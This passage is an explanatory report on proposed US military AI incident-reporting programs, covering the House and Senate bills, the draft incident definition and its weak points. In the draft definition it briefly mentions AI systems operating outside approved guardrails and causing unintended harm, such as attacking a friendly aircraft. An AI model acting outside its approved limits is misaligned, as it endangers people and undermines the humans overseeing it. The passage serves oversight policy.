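### Reporting incidents with military AI

Representatives Sara Jacobs, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran proposed a reporting program for military AI that would cover systems from development to operation, including risks that arise when people and machines work together. The House included it in the annual defense bill that it passed on July 22, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). The bill was still pending in October, when the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to put strong safeguards in it in *Congress Should Put Commonsense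 Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the proposed Pentagon program as the first of its kind. Under the draft, an incident would include any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside approved guardrails, or performs materially worse. Both Pentagon staff and contractors' employees could report incidents, and the draft provides for protected disclosures.

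This design would address several of the failures described above. It counts near-misses and lets a developer's engineer report a fault that managers have dismissed. But the alert calls other details vague, and the program would be inside the Pentagon, whereas NASA is independent of the FAA. People may not trust the program if the officials who receive the reports also answer to those who bought the system.

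The definition could also leave out failures such as a broken IFF transponder, which is not AI but could lead an AI system to attack a friendly aircraft. And because the definition refers to approved guardrails, an office that approved fewer of them would have fewer violations to report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) acknowledges a similar problem with its own proposal, which defines an incident as an event that undermines a developer's claims about safety. This would give developers an incentive to make as few claims as possible.

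A separate bipartisan Senate bill would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported in October. The Pentagon would also need to enforce any new requirements. That month Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects, some for recognizing targets, did not always closely follow the department's existing guidelines.
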